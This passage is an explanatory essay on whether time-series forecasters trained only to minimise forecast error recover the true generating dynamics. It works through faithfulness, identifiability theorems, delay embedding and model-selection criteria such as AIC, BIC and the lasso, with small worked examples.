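# Whether forecasting models reveal the true dynamics better when trained only to predict or when built to explain

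## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

A forecasting model predicts future values of one or more time series from past values. In finance, health care and environmental monitoring, the forecasts are usually the goal. Scientists often also want the model to provide an account of the system behind the data, including which variables act on which, after what delay and under what equation. Researchers disagree about how to get a true account. Some train the model only to predict and then examine what it has learned, while others build it to explain from the start.

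A small artificial example introduces most of the vocabulary. Suppose a computer produces a series by the rule

X(t) = 0.5·X(t−3) + 0.5·X(t−7) + noise

A program can generate a series by making each new value 0.5 times the value three steps back plus 0.5 times the value seven steps back, plus a small random disturbance. The distances 3 and 7 are called lags. The program is the generating process, a term that also covers real systems such as a river or a population of neurons. The rule it runs is the governing equation, which gives the system's next state from its present state, here the last seven values. For a system that changes continuously, the governing equation gives the state's rate of change. Each 0.5 is a transition coefficient, the signed number that multiplies a past value of one series in the forecast of that series or another.

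Someone who has only the list of values must infer the rule from them. With five such series, each of which may depend on the values of all five at any of the last ten steps, there are 5 × 5 × 10 = 250 transition coefficients to estimate. If the five series do not affect one another, ten of these coefficients equal 0.5 and the other 240 are zero.

### The claim and its reasons

These five series form one of eight problems that Barić and Horvatić (2025, revised June 2026) use in *DCIts* (Deep Convolutional Interpreter for Time Series) to test a forecaster they designed. Their network takes a window of recent values, computes a transition coefficient for every series and lag in the window, multiplies each value by its coefficient, and adds up the products to get the forecast. It is trained only to minimise forecast error.

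They write that they chose this out of a "conviction" that training on forecasts "fosters more genuine and causally interpretable insights" than optimising for interpretability directly. They think methods that "impose excessive structure" on the expected explanation can distort it or miss it altogether.

Their main reason is that a model designed around the forecasting task should end up close to the equations that generated the data. They add that the model produces coefficients with each forecast, so it can reflect a change in the governing equation, such as when one equation applies while some input is high and another while it is low. They also appeal to the usual practice in physics of starting with a linear description and adding higher-order terms only as needed. Finally, they want a method that works on any type of data.

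"Conviction" is the right word because these are reasons for a design choice, not experimental findings. The argument depends mainly on inferring from a good forecast that the model's equation matches the true one, and Barić and Horvatić accept that inference only with reservations. In the first version of the paper, they warn that tuning settings such as the learning rate on predictive performance risks overfitting to that objective "while neglecting interpretability". This warning makes sense only if a lower forecast error does not always bring the model closer to the true equation.

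### Two meanings of "faithful"

An explanation is faithful to the process when it matches the generating process. It may match single coefficients, the whole governing equation, or only long-run statistics. Long-run statistics are properties of a system over long times, such as the shape of the region it visits and how fast nearby trajectories separate. Without a qualifier, "faithful" means faithful to the process.

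Research on explainable AI mostly uses the word for something else, namely how well an explanation captures the behaviour of the model. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) gives a common way to measure this. For every input x in some set, one compares the model's output f(x) with the output that the explanation E implies, and sums the differences:

Σ L( f(x), E(f, x)(x) )

Here L is any measure of the gap between two outputs. The formula does not include the process that generated the data, so an explanation that scores well is faithful to the model, whether or not the model resembles that process.

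The two can come apart even in the series with lags 3 and 7. The value X(t−3) came from the same rule three steps earlier, so it equals 0.5·X(t−6) + 0.5·X(t−10) plus noise. Substituting this into the rule gives a different forecaster:

X(t) ≈ 0.25·X(t−6) + 0.5·X(t−7) + 0.25·X(t−10)

A list of this forecaster's coefficients would be perfectly faithful to the model but wrong about the process, because it omits lag 3 and includes two lags that the generating rule never uses. With noise, the forecaster's mean squared error is 25 per cent higher than the true rule's, so training on forecasts would favour the true rule. Without noise, the two forecast equally well. Dynamics are identifiable when the available data and the stated assumptions determine them uniquely, and forecast error alone does not do this in the noiseless case.

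Real cases are harder to spot. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) discusses networks that DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained in 2021 to detect a viral respiratory infection from chest X-rays. Maps of the influential image regions highlighted, among other things, the markers that label the left and right sides of the body. These maps were faithful to the model, since exchanging the markers of a positive and a negative image changed the output much more than exchanging equally large patches chosen at random. But the markers had nothing to do with the disease. They indicated where an image came from, and the positive and negative images came from different sources. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

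The opposite case also occurs. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) used measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response. They made the response the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, so they knew which genes determined it. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep a few inputs from each correlated group and drop the rest. They explained the fitted model with two versions of Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among inputs. The interventional version credits only inputs that the model uses, while the observational version spreads credit across correlated inputs, even those the model doesn't use.

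The observational version recovered more of the 40 true genes at every position in the ranking, so it came closer to the true process even though it was less faithful to the model. This won't always work, because an input can correlate with a cause without being one. When Chen and colleagues left body mass index out of a mortality model, the same method still assigned importance to it. They recommend the interventional version for a loan applicant who wants to know why a bank's model turned her down, because the goal there is to explain the model.

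Oh and Jin conclude that if two models always give the same correct outputs, tests of accuracy and faithfulness cannot identify which one works internally as the phenomenon does. An accuracy test compares outputs with outcomes, and both models pass. A faithfulness test compares an explanation with the model it describes, and both models' explanations pass too. Neither test uses the structure of the phenomenon, so combining them doesn't help. Identifying the right model takes outside evidence, such as established theory or an experiment on the phenomenon itself.

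In DCIts the forecast is the weighted sum of past values, so the weights correctly describe the model's calculation by construction. The claim about forecasting therefore has to be tested by checking whether the weights also match the process that generated the data. Barić and Horvatić use "faithfulness" for both kinds of match. In their comparison of models it concerns how reliably explanations account for the model's predictions, while elsewhere "perfect faithfulness" means agreement with the coefficients that generated the data.

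### Three contrasts in one

By-product interpretability is readable structure in a model trained only to minimise forecast error. Directly optimised interpretability is readable structure that the designer gets by adding an explanation term to the training loss or by restricting the model's form. DCIts fits both definitions, because its loss contains only forecast error but its form makes every forecast a sum of past values multiplied by coefficients. The contrast between "by-product" and "optimised" therefore mixes three choices that a designer can make separately.

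A designer can add terms to the training loss besides the forecast error. The forecaster in *ConceptTS* (2026) is a concept bottleneck, a network that passes its information through units with human-readable meanings. Its loss has seven weighted terms, only one of which is the forecast error. Three others push the concept units towards labels that a language model supplied. The other three smooth the joins between parts of the forecast, keep each concept from settling at a constant value, and limit a side channel that bypasses the concepts. The weight on the side-channel term directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

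Forecasters also choose how tightly to restrict the form of a model. *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods* (Januschowski, Gasthaus and colleagues, 2022) describes the two ends of this scale. Neural networks make few structural assumptions and need a lot of data. In one demonstration, a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, used a million observations to learn how the strength of a noise rose and fell, with no hint about the pattern. Classical statistical models can represent only the patterns their designer assumed, but they need little data if the assumptions are right. Such assumptions are one source of inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learning method prefer one solution over others that fit the data equally well. Neural networks also have inductive biases, but these are less visible.

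Restricting a model's form makes it easier to interpret but doesn't make the interpretation true. The coefficients of a linear model look easy to interpret, but Januschowski and colleagues call this simplicity deceptive because adding an input that correlates with the existing ones changes the coefficients, sometimes even their signs. Oh and Jin make a related point about models that designers constrain to share the phenomenon's causal structure. An explanation of such a model may well be true of the world, but the structure comes from the designer's assumption, not from training. The model can also still work quite differently from the phenomenon at levels of detail finer than the constraint specifies. By this reasoning, DCIts assumes rather than discovers that a forecast is a weighted sum of past values, though it can discover which weights are not zero.

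The last choice is when people read the structure. DCIts must compute its coefficients before it can forecast, so the structure is available with every prediction. The same is true of N-BEATS, a network by Oreshkin and colleagues that builds its forecast from an explicit trend and an explicit seasonal pattern. With a free-form network, people look for the structure after training. They can compute Shapley values or train a probe, a simple model that estimates a chosen quantity from the network's internal activations. They can also use symbolic regression to search for a short formula that fits the network's inputs and outputs. Symbolic regression applied directly to the data produces a forecaster.

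| Family of method | Training loss | Form of the model | When people read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear autoregression | Forecast error alone | Restricted: one fixed coefficient per series and lag | During prediction |
| Free-form network with Shapley values, probes or symbolic regression | Forecast error alone | Free | Afterwards |
| Attention-based network (learned weights on the inputs) | Usually forecast error alone | Partly restricted | During prediction |
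| N-BEATS with trend and seasonality | Forecast error alone | Restricted to those two components | During prediction |
| DCIts | Forecast error alone | Restricted: a weighted sum, with weights that vary with the input | During prediction |
| Concept bottleneck, as in ConceptTS | Forecast error plus explanation terms | Restricted, apart from a side channel | During prediction |
| Symbolic regression on the data | Error plus a penalty on length | Restricted to short formulas | During prediction |

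Most of these families differ in more than one column. If DCIts recovered the true lags of some process and a concept bottleneck did not, the result alone would not show whether the loss or the form was the cause. A clean test of the claim about training would be to train one architecture twice on data from a known process, with and without an explanation term.

### Two opposing positions

Chemeris (2026), in the essay *What's Wrong With The Current Time-Series Deep Learning?*, takes the contrary view on the training loss. He writes that understanding should not be an accidental by-product of forecasting; "it should be the training target". In classical forecasting, a person supplies the understanding by choosing the variables, assumptions and loss function. Nobody can do that by hand for every use of a foundation model, a large model that many users apply to many different series, so the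 model has to acquire the understanding in training.

Chemeris's remedy is to predict the next latent state instead of the next observation. The latent state consists of the variables that drive a system but that nobody observes directly. He includes the system's current regime, its constraints and what has recently changed. From a good estimate of the state, one could derive whatever observations one needs. He concedes that recovering the state depends on how complete the observations are. He also limits the argument to foundation models and says that small models for a single task face different problems, so the argument doesn't cover much of the work on recovering equations.

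Chemeris disagrees with Barić and Horvatić less than the wording suggests. He still wants a model that learns by predicting, but with a different target, and he does not require that people be able to interpret the result. He supports his argument with no experiments and does not say how to check a predicted state that nobody can observe.

Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction Versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, doubts that one model can serve both prediction and understanding. Her cases are models that relate brain activity to movements or images, but her argument also applies to models that forecast a series from its own past. She takes her test of understanding from the philosopher Henk de Regt, who holds that scientists understand a theory if they can see its characteristic consequences without doing the exact calculation.

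An early method for reading intended arm movements from the motor cortex passes the test. It assigns each neuron a preferred direction and adds up the directions, weighted by how strongly the neurons fire. If a "down" neuron fires strongly and a "left" neuron fires moderately, anyone can tell without a computer that the method will read the movement as down and slightly to the left. The method assumes, falsely, that preferred directions are evenly spread. Recurrent networks later outperformed the best of the linear methods that followed it, but their builders can't work out in this way what the networks will output.

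Chirimuuta argues that this is a lasting problem with the tools. The networks predict well because they approximate a very complicated nonlinear function, and that complexity also makes them hard to understand. Even if someone extracted the full equation from a trained network, it would have too many terms for a scientist to see how changing one alters the behaviour. Simple models give understanding even though they are false, and she thinks this is partly because they leave so much out.

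She thus shares half of the view behind DCIts, since she finds it reasonable to assume that models which predict better do so because they represent the real computation more accurately. Oh and Jin reject this assumption. But she denies that people can read the accurate model. She thinks the trade-off holds only where simple functions approximate the system badly and scientists want predictions outside controlled conditions. The series with lags 3 and 7 is not such a system, because its true rule can be written on one line. If a system's true rule has hundreds of interacting terms, an explanation could be faithful to the process and still be of little use to a reader.

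## Checking whether the data can determine the dynamics

When two equations forecast equally well, as they did for the noiseless series with lags 3 and 7, the data cannot determine which is correct. The choice then depends on the inductive bias in a network trained only on forecasts, and on the designer's restrictions in a model built to explain. Either choice may be wrong, and more training on the same data will not reveal the error.

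### One orbit fits many laws

Suppose a body of mass 1 moves round a centre in a circle of radius 1 at speed 1. Its acceleration towards the centre is its speed squared divided by the radius, which is 1, so the force on it is also 1. Assume that the force is central, meaning it points at the centre and its strength depends only on the distance r. The orbit then determines the strength at distance 1 but at no other distance. The laws r (an ideal spring), 1/r and 1/r² (Newton's gravitation) all have strength 1 at that distance, so each predicts the orbit perfectly for as long as it lasts.

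A second circular orbit, at radius 4, separates them:

| Force law | Strength at radius 4 | Speed of a circular orbit there | Period, relative to the first orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 1/r | 1/4 | 1 | 4 |
| 1/r² | 1/16 | 1/2 | 8 |

One measured period therefore rules out two of the three laws. It doesn't rule out every alternative, because adding any multiple of (r − 1)(r − 4) to the correct law doesn't change the force at r = 1 or r = 4. An elongated orbit would rule out more, because the body would pass through a range of distances and its acceleration would give the strength of the force at each one.

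Neither a longer recording of the first orbit nor a more accurate forecast of it would reveal more about the dynamics. The same limit applies to transformers trained on planetary orbits.

### Coefficients that vary with the input

A different ambiguity affects models that forecast by multiplying past values by coefficients and adding the results. Suppose the latest values of two series are 1 and 2, and the model forecasts 4. The coefficients (4, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 1) all give this forecast. With the first pair, the whole forecast comes from the first series. With the second, it all comes from the second series, and with the third, half comes from each.

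If the coefficients are fixed, more data settle the matter. For the values (1, 1), the three pairs forecast 4, 2 and 3, so one more observation shows which is right. If the coefficients may change with the input, more data need not help. Suppose the true rule is 2·x₁·x₂, twice the product of the two values. A model can write this rule in at least three ways:

- (2x₂)·x₁ + 0·x₂
- 0·x₁ + (2x₁)·x₂
- x₂·x₁ + x₁·x₂

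At the input (1, 2), these are the three pairs above. They also agree at every other input, so even unlimited noiseless data could not distinguish them.

Let θ(x) be the list of coefficients at input x, so that the forecast is θ(x)·x, the sum of each value times its coefficient. Adding any list v(x) for which v(x)·x = 0 to θ(x) leaves the forecast unchanged. If x contains two values, v(x) can be any multiple of (x₂, −x₁). If x contains n values and is not zero, the coefficients can change in n − 1 independent ways without changing the forecast. A model that forecasts one series from ten past values of each of five series has 50 coefficients for each forecast, and the forecast determines only one combination of them.

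Control engineers know this well because they deliberately rewrite nonlinear systems in this form. Schoukens and Tóth (2018), in *Linear Parameter Varying Representation of a class of MIMO Nonlinear Systems*, give the example of two masses joined by springs, where one force is a velocity multiplied by the sine of a position. One can write this force as a coefficient (the sine) times the velocity, as a different coefficient times the position, or as a mix of the two in any proportion. All these versions describe the same motion.

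Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, proposed a way to choose. A self-explaining network starts from a linear model and lets a neural network set the coefficients afresh for each input. They point out that without further constraints such a model is "surely no more interpretable" than any other deep network. So they add a penalty to the training loss. When the inputs are the raw values, the penalty is

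‖ ∇f(x) − θ(x) ‖

Here the gradient ∇f(x) lists how fast the forecast changes as each input changes. When the penalty is small, each coefficient comes close to describing how a small change in its input would affect the forecast, as it would in a linear model. The weight λ sets how much accuracy the designer will give up to reduce the penalty.

Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2021), in *Interpretable Models for Granger Causality Using Self-explaining Neural Networks*, adapted the idea to time series. One series Granger-causes another if its past values affect the other's next value in a model that also includes the past of all the remaining series. Their model has a matrix of coefficients for each lag, and each matrix varies with the values at that lag. They replaced the gradient penalty with one that shrinks the coefficients towards zero and another that penalises changes in the coefficients from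 one time step to the next. Without those changes, the model is an ordinary linear autoregression on the training data. On simulated series, the model identified the true links about as well as the strongest competing methods and more accurately classified effects as positive or negative.

These penalties don't all select the same coefficients. Suppose a model has learned the rule 2·x₁·x₂ exactly. At the input (1, 2) its gradient is (4, 2), which is 2 away from the coefficient pair (4, 0), about 2.2 from (2, 1) and 4 from (0, 2), so the gradient penalty favours (4, 0). The shrinking penalty of Marcinkevičs and Vogt averages the sum of the absolute coefficients and the sum of their squares. This gives 10 for (4, 0), 4 for (2, 1) and 3 for (0, 2), which reverses the ranking. The penalty on changes over time depends on how the series move. If the first series varies slowly and the second quickly,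 it favours the version with coefficient 2x₁ on the second series, because that coefficient changes slowly.

Each penalty is therefore an assumption about the process. It helps if the true coefficients are small or slow to change, but forecast error can't show whether they are. Leaving out the penalty doesn't remove the ambiguity. DCIts has no such penalty, so its architecture and the course of training determine which coefficients it learns.

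### Hidden variables and delay embedding

So far, the data have included every variable that matters. Instruments often record only some of them, so past values have to substitute for the rest. A pendulum's position alone doesn't determine its future, because the pendulum may be swinging left or right, but two positions in quick succession do. Delay embedding extends this idea by replacing the unobserved state with a list of values of one measured quantity at successive times.

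Floris Takens proved in 1981 that this works under fairly general conditions. *How much information about a dynamical system do its recurrences contain?* (Robinson and Thiel, 2007) states the theorem for a system whose possible states form a smooth, bounded surface of some dimension m. The rule must be smooth and reversible, and the measured quantity must depend smoothly on the state. Then a list of 2m + 1 successive values generically identifies the state, meaning that any exception can be removed by slightly changing the rule or the measurement. The theorem assumes a system without noise, though *Statistical inference for dynamical systems* (2012) mentions later versions for noisy systems. Because the match between states and lists is one-to-one and smooth in both directions, a model that correctly forecasts the lists has found the true dynamics up to a smooth change of coordinates.

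Many long-run properties stay the same under this change. *Stabilizing Embedology* (2016) lists the number and types of fixed points and repeating orbits, the dimension of the attractor (the region where the system ends up), and the Lyapunov exponents, which measure how fast nearby trajectories separate. Entropies, which measure how fast the system generates unpredictability, also stay the same.

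Reconstruction does not preserve distances, so states that are close together can land far apart, and distant ones can land close together. The shape of an attractor in three dimensions can also change. For attractors with a single central hole, Romanazzi, Lefranc and Gilmore (2007), in *Embeddings of low-dimensional strange attractors*, found exactly three topological properties that depend on the embedding: whether the attractor is left- or right-handed, how many overall twists it has, and what kind of knot it forms. The mechanism that produces the chaos is the same in every embedding. *Global Topology from an Embedding* (2007) reaches the same conclusion about the mechanism for attractors with more holes.

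The most serious loss for someone reading a forecaster's coefficients is the form of the equation. A sine wave sampled six times per cycle obeys X(t) = X(t−1) − X(t−2) exactly. Sampled four times per cycle, the same wave obeys X(t) = −X(t−2), so lag 1 drops out. The lags therefore depend partly on how often someone measured the wave. Both rules are correct and give the right frequency if one knows the sampling interval. But if the wave is the position of a mass on a spring, neither rule contains the velocity that appears in the physical equations. The choice of delay also matters in practice, and *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (2026) states that the quality of the reconstructed attractor is highly sensitive to it.

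Some forecasters learn a latent state instead of using a list of delays, but the choice of coordinates remains open. Suppose two latent variables don't interact, and at each step one shrinks to 0.5 of its value and the other to 0.9. Now describe the same system by their sum s and their difference d:

s(t+1) = 0.7·s(t) − 0.2·d(t)

d(t+1) = −0.2·s(t) + 0.7·d(t)

The new variables appear to act on each other, although the forecasts of anything measurable are the same. For a linear system with n latent variables, *Model Boundary Approximation Method as a Unifying Framework for Balanced Truncation* (2019) counts n² parameters that the relation between inputs and outputs does not determine. Just as many can remain undetermined when the dynamics are nonlinear. *Self-supervised contrastive learning performs non-linear system identification* (2024) proves that, under stated assumptions, its training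 method recovers the latent state and its dynamics up to a linear map and a shift. This is a strong result, but an undetermined linear map can still make independent variables look coupled, as in the example above.

Interventions can remove most of this ambiguity. In *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026) study models in which an experimenter sets the values of some latent variables, so that these no longer depend on their own past. They assume that the noise in the latent dynamics is Gaussian and that different latent states give different noise-free observations. Under these and some technical conditions, recordings made without interventions determine the latent state up to a linear map and a shift. If, for every pair of latent variables, some intervention acts on one and not the other, only the order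 of the variables and the scale and zero point of each remain undetermined. This is enough to show which variables affect which others.

They tried this on three simulated models of how a brain reaches a decision. In one model the activity decays to a resting point, in another it adds up evidence along a line, and in the third it falls into one of two stable states. These mechanisms can produce indistinguishable trajectories. With interventions, a nonlinear model recovered all three in the best of its ten training runs. A linear model recovered the first two but merged the third's two stable states into one. A nonlinear model without interventions, tested in a separate demonstration on a system with two stable states, failed to recover the transitions between them.

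### What the uniqueness theorems require

The older theory of structural identifiability is about whether perfect measurements would determine an equation's parameters when its form is already known. They wouldn't if, for example, two parameters appeared only as a product, because doubling one and halving the other would leave every measurement unchanged. Learning an equation from scratch is harder because its form is also unknown.

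Scholl, Bacho and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations*, worked out when a solution determines its equation. They begin with a class of allowed equations and a list of terms that may appear in them, such as the measured quantity u and its derivatives. If the class is closed under addition and subtraction, the equation is unique exactly when no nonzero function in the class equals zero on all the data. Adding such a function to an equation that fits gives another that fits, and the difference between any two equations that fit is such a function. On the circular orbit, 1/r − 1/r² is such a function, because it equals zero at r = 1.

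The larger the class, the more functions can vanish on the data, and the more the data have to cover:

| Allowed equations | When the data determine the equation |
|---|---|
| Linear in the listed terms | Exactly when no term is a fixed linear combination of the others along the data |
| Polynomial or algebraic | Exactly when no nonzero polynomial in the terms vanishes on all the data |
| Analytic (equal to a power series near every point) | Whenever, at some point, the terms vary independently of one another over time and space |
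| Any continuous function | Exactly when the data come arbitrarily close to every combination of values of the terms |

The condition for analytic equations is sufficient but not necessary. It is also of little use for a single time series, where time is the only variable and two or more terms therefore can't vary independently.

Waves provide a case similar to the orbit. The Korteweg–de Vries equation describes waves in shallow water, and one of its solutions is a single hump that travels at a constant speed c without changing shape. The same hump also solves a much simpler equation, in which every wave travels at speed c. Symbolic regression that favors short formulas would select the simpler equation. A second hump of a different height would reveal the mistake, because taller humps travel faster under the Korteweg–de Vries equation.

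Whether the data determine a single equation also depends on how many terms the researcher allows. Among linear equations that give u″ in terms of u and u′, the sine wave satisfies only u″ = −u. If the researcher instead looks for a linear equation that gives u‴ in terms of u, u′ and u″, the sine wave satisfies u‴ = −u′ + k·(u″ + u) for every number k.

A single trajectory identifies almost every linear system dx/dt = Ax when the coefficient matrix A is dense, a result many researchers rely on. *Identifiability Challenges in Sparse Linear Ordinary Differential Equations* (Casolo, Becker and Kilbertus, 2025) shows that this doesn't hold for sparse matrices, where most variables don't act on most others. Stanhope and colleagues showed that a trajectory identifies A exactly when it isn't confined to a lower-dimensional subspace. In some systems, every trajectory is confined to one. For example,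 if x and y both decay at rate 1 and start at 1 and 2, then y is always twice x, so dx/dt = −x and dx/dt = −y/2 both fit. Other starting values change the ratio between x and y but leave the same ambiguity.

Sparse systems often cannot be identified from a single trajectory. For instance, if two variables never change, no trajectory can show which of them acts on a third. Casolo and colleagues show that if each coefficient in a random ten-variable system has a 90 per cent chance of being zero, there is at least a 91 per cent chance that no single trajectory can identify the system. The gene regulation network of the bacterium *E. coli* is sparser than the level at which they expect this problem.

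They then fitted simulated systems with two methods: SINDy, which selects a few active terms from a list, and a neural differential equation restricted to linear form with a penalty on its coefficients. They kept only the fits that reproduced the observed trajectory well. Among these, the sparser the true system, the more often both methods put the zeros in the wrong places. The exception was SINDy on small, very sparse systems, where setting small coefficients to zero happened to match the truth. Both methods favor sparse answers and the true systems were sparse, so this is good evidence that a sensible inductive bias doesn't make up for missing information.

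In nonlinear systems, chaos can supply the missing information. Shumaylov, Zaika and colleagues (2025), in *When is a System Discoverable from Data?*, prove that one trajectory can determine a system among all continuous ones exactly when, for any two regions, some state in the first eventually reaches the second. Most definitions of chaos include this property. Among analytic systems, it is enough for the system to be chaotic on an attractor whose dimension exceeds the number of variables minus one. The Lorenz system, a three-variable model of convection, meets this condition because its attractor has a dimension of about 2.06.

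Conserved quantities make the dynamics harder to determine from data. Every central force conserves angular momentum, so the angular momentum L keeps some value L₀ along a given orbit. Adding (L − L₀) times an arbitrary function to the equations of motion therefore leaves that orbit unchanged. Prior knowledge can resolve this ambiguity. If one assumes that the force is central and analytic, an elongated orbit gives its strength over a range of distances, which determines its strength at all other distances. Shumaylov and colleagues prove a related result for systems with a known conservation law, and conclude that such knowledge is mathematically necessary for non-chaotic systems. This counts against the view that imposed structure mainly distorts, at least when the structure is correct.

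The paper's subtitle, *Discovery Requires Chaos*, is stronger than its theorems. The paper describes a non-chaotic system that spirals to rest and is still unique among analytic systems. It also acknowledges that researchers can recover non-chaotic systems by searching a restricted class or using many more trajectories. Its warning about benchmarks seems more important. Most standard test systems are chaotic, so a method that recovers their equations may fail on a machine designed to be stable.

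Noise inside the process can help determine the dynamics because it pushes the system into states it would otherwise not visit, which is why it separated the two forecasters for the series with lags 3 and 7. Noise in the measurements can make candidate equations harder to tell apart. *Robust identifiability for symbolic recovery of differential equations* (Hauger and Scholl, 2024) extends the uniqueness tests to noisy data and identifies cases where the noise is too strong for any reliable conclusion.

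### Five checks before fitting

These checks concern the data, so they apply equally to a network trained only on forecasts and to a model built to explain.

- Do the recordings start from varied states? For a linear system without noise, as many starting states as there are variables are enough, provided none is a linear combination of the others. For other systems, write down two or three rival laws and find a starting state from which their forecasts differ, as with the orbit at radius 4.
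- Did anything outside disturb the system at known times? A system at rest or in a steady cycle reveals little about how it would behave elsewhere. If there are latent variables, check that for every pair some disturbance acted on one and not the other.
- Is the sampling fast enough? A wave sampled four times per cycle gives the same values as a faster wave that completes one and a quarter cycles between samples. The results of Scholl and colleagues and of Casolo and colleagues assume a continuous record, so they don't cover this problem.
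- Could a variable that matters be missing? Casolo and colleagues note that identification is then generally impossible without strong assumptions about how the measurements depend on the full state. Without such assumptions, claim only the properties that survive a change of coordinates, such as dimension and Lyapunov exponents.
- Do the inputs move together? For every pair of variables, multiply their values at each time and add up the products over the recording. If the resulting matrix has no inverse, a linear system is not identifiable from that trajectory, and if it nearly lacks one, small errors in the data can change the coefficients greatly. Do the same for the candidate terms of an equation. On the circular orbit, r, 1/r and 1/r² all equal 1 throughout, so no method can tell them apart.

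## Why the lowest forecast error does not pick out the true model

Even when a recording passes these checks, so that enough data of the same kind would determine the dynamics, the researcher has limited data and must choose among many fitted models. Most people choose the model with the lowest error on data kept out of training. This works well for forecasting but less well for finding the generating process, because a false model can forecast better than the true one, and many false models can forecast almost equally well.

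### Explaining and predicting as separate goals

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, argues that researchers in many fields confuse explaining with predicting. By explaining she means using a statistical model to test a theory about causes, and by predicting she means estimating new observations. These goals can favour different models because of how the expected error of a prediction breaks down:

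expected squared error = noise + bias² + estimation variance

Noise is the randomness that would remain even if we knew the true rule. Bias comes from using the wrong form of model, such as one that leaves out a cause. Estimation variance comes from estimating the coefficients from a limited sample. A researcher who wants to explain tries to minimise bias, while a forecaster minimises the sum of all three and will accept some bias if that reduces the variance by more.

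This affects which variables end up in a model. Medical researchers often keep smoking in a model of a health condition even when its coefficient isn't statistically significant, while a forecaster may drop a variable whose coefficient is significant but small. In the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, a leading team found that attributes such as actors and directors explained some of the viewers' behaviour but did not improve its best models. Anyone who read those models as an explanation of viewers' tastes would wrongly conclude that actors don't matter.

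Shmueli denies that a model must be truer because it predicts better, but she thinks researchers can pursue both prediction and explanation. She recommends reporting how well a model does on both, and she values predictive models as a source of new causal hypotheses. She also quotes the statistician Leo Breiman's advice to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why", which is close to Barić and Horvatić's position.

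### When leaving out a real cause improves the forecast

Suppose x₁ and x₂ both cause y, and the true rule is y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + noise. The noise has variance 1, x₂ has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with x₁, and the researcher has 100 observations.

If the researcher leaves out x₂, every forecast misses the term β₂x₂, which adds its average square, β₂², to the expected squared error. If she keeps x₂, she has to estimate β₂, and the variance of her estimate is the noise variance divided by both the number of observations and the variance of x₂. Here that is 1/100 = 0.01. The error in the estimate multiplies x₂ in each forecast, so it adds about 0.01 to the expected squared error. Leaving out x₂ therefore lowers the expected squared error when β₂² is less than about 0.01, or when β₂ is between about −0.1 and 0.1.

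If β₂ = 0.05, leaving out x₂ adds 0.0025 to the expected squared error, while estimating its coefficient adds about 0.01. Apart from the error from estimating β₁, which is the same for both models, the expected squared error is 1.0025 for the false model and about 1.01 for the true one. The false model's error is less than one per cent lower, but a researcher who selects on forecast error will tend to choose it.

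Shmueli gives a general condition, due to Wu, Harris and McAuley, for leaving out q variables at once:

qσ² > β₂′X₂′(I − H₁)X₂β₂

Here σ² is the noise variance. The right-hand side takes the part of the omitted variables' contribution that the remaining variables can't reproduce, squares it and adds it up over the observations. For a single omitted variable of variance 1, whose correlation with the one that remains is ρ, omission helps when its coefficient is smaller than about

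σ / √( n(1 − ρ²) )

where n is the number of observations. With a correlation of 0.9, the threshold in the example rises from 0.1 to 0.23. This matters for time series because successive values of a series usually resemble each other, so a neighbouring lag can stand in for the true one. More data lower the threshold. With 400 observations it is 0.05, and above that number the weak cause in the example earns its place.

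Coefficients of 0.5, like those in the series with lags 3 and 7, are well above the threshold at 100 observations. The model with the lowest forecast error is more likely to differ from the true one in systems where many weak influences act together, because leaving most of them out may give the best forecasts.

### What AIC, BIC and the lasso select

Forecast error can also favour models with too many variables. Two common criteria for choosing a model show why. Both reward a high likelihood L, the probability that the fitted model gives to the data, and charge for each of the k estimated parameters:

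AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) are both used to compare models, and lower values are better. Akaike derived AIC to find the model that will best predict new data. Shmueli cites the philosopher Elliott Sober, who concluded that AIC estimates the predictive accuracy of a family of models, while BIC estimates the family's average likelihood.

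AIC favours adding a variable only if it raises 2 ln L by more than 2. BIC requires a rise of more than ln n, which is 4.6 for 100 observations and 9.2 for 10,000. Even an irrelevant variable raises 2 ln L a little by chance. In large samples, this rise is distributed approximately as the square of a standard normal variable, so it exceeds 2 about 16 per cent of the time, however many observations there are. The chances of keeping a variable in the regression above are as follows.

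| Criterion and number of observations | Keeps an irrelevant variable | Keeps a real cause with coefficient 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| AIC, 100 | 16% | 21% |
| BIC, 100 | 3% | 5% |
| AIC, 10,000 | 16% | over 99.9% |
| BIC, 10,000 | 0.2% | 98% |

If the true model is among the candidates, the chance that BIC selects it approaches certainty as the data grow. AIC has no such guarantee, because its 16 per cent chance of including a given irrelevant variable does not shrink with more data. In small samples, though, the penalty that helps BIC exclude irrelevant variables also makes it leave out some real ones.

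The forecasting problem with five separate series has 240 irrelevant coefficients. If the inputs were uncorrelated and the researcher had 10,000 observations, on average AIC would keep about 38 of them and BIC fewer than one. Those 38 false links would raise the mean squared error by only about 0.3 per cent, so a forecaster would hardly notice them. But in a map of which series acts on which, they would outnumber the ten true links by almost four to one.

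The lasso has a similar problem for a different reason. It minimises the squared error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. When the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, this moves every least-squares estimate towards zero by the same amount and drops the variables whose estimates reach zero. Researchers usually choose the penalty strength that gives the lowest error on held-out data, but that strength controls both how many irrelevant variables the lasso drops and how much it shrinks the coefficients of the relevant ones.

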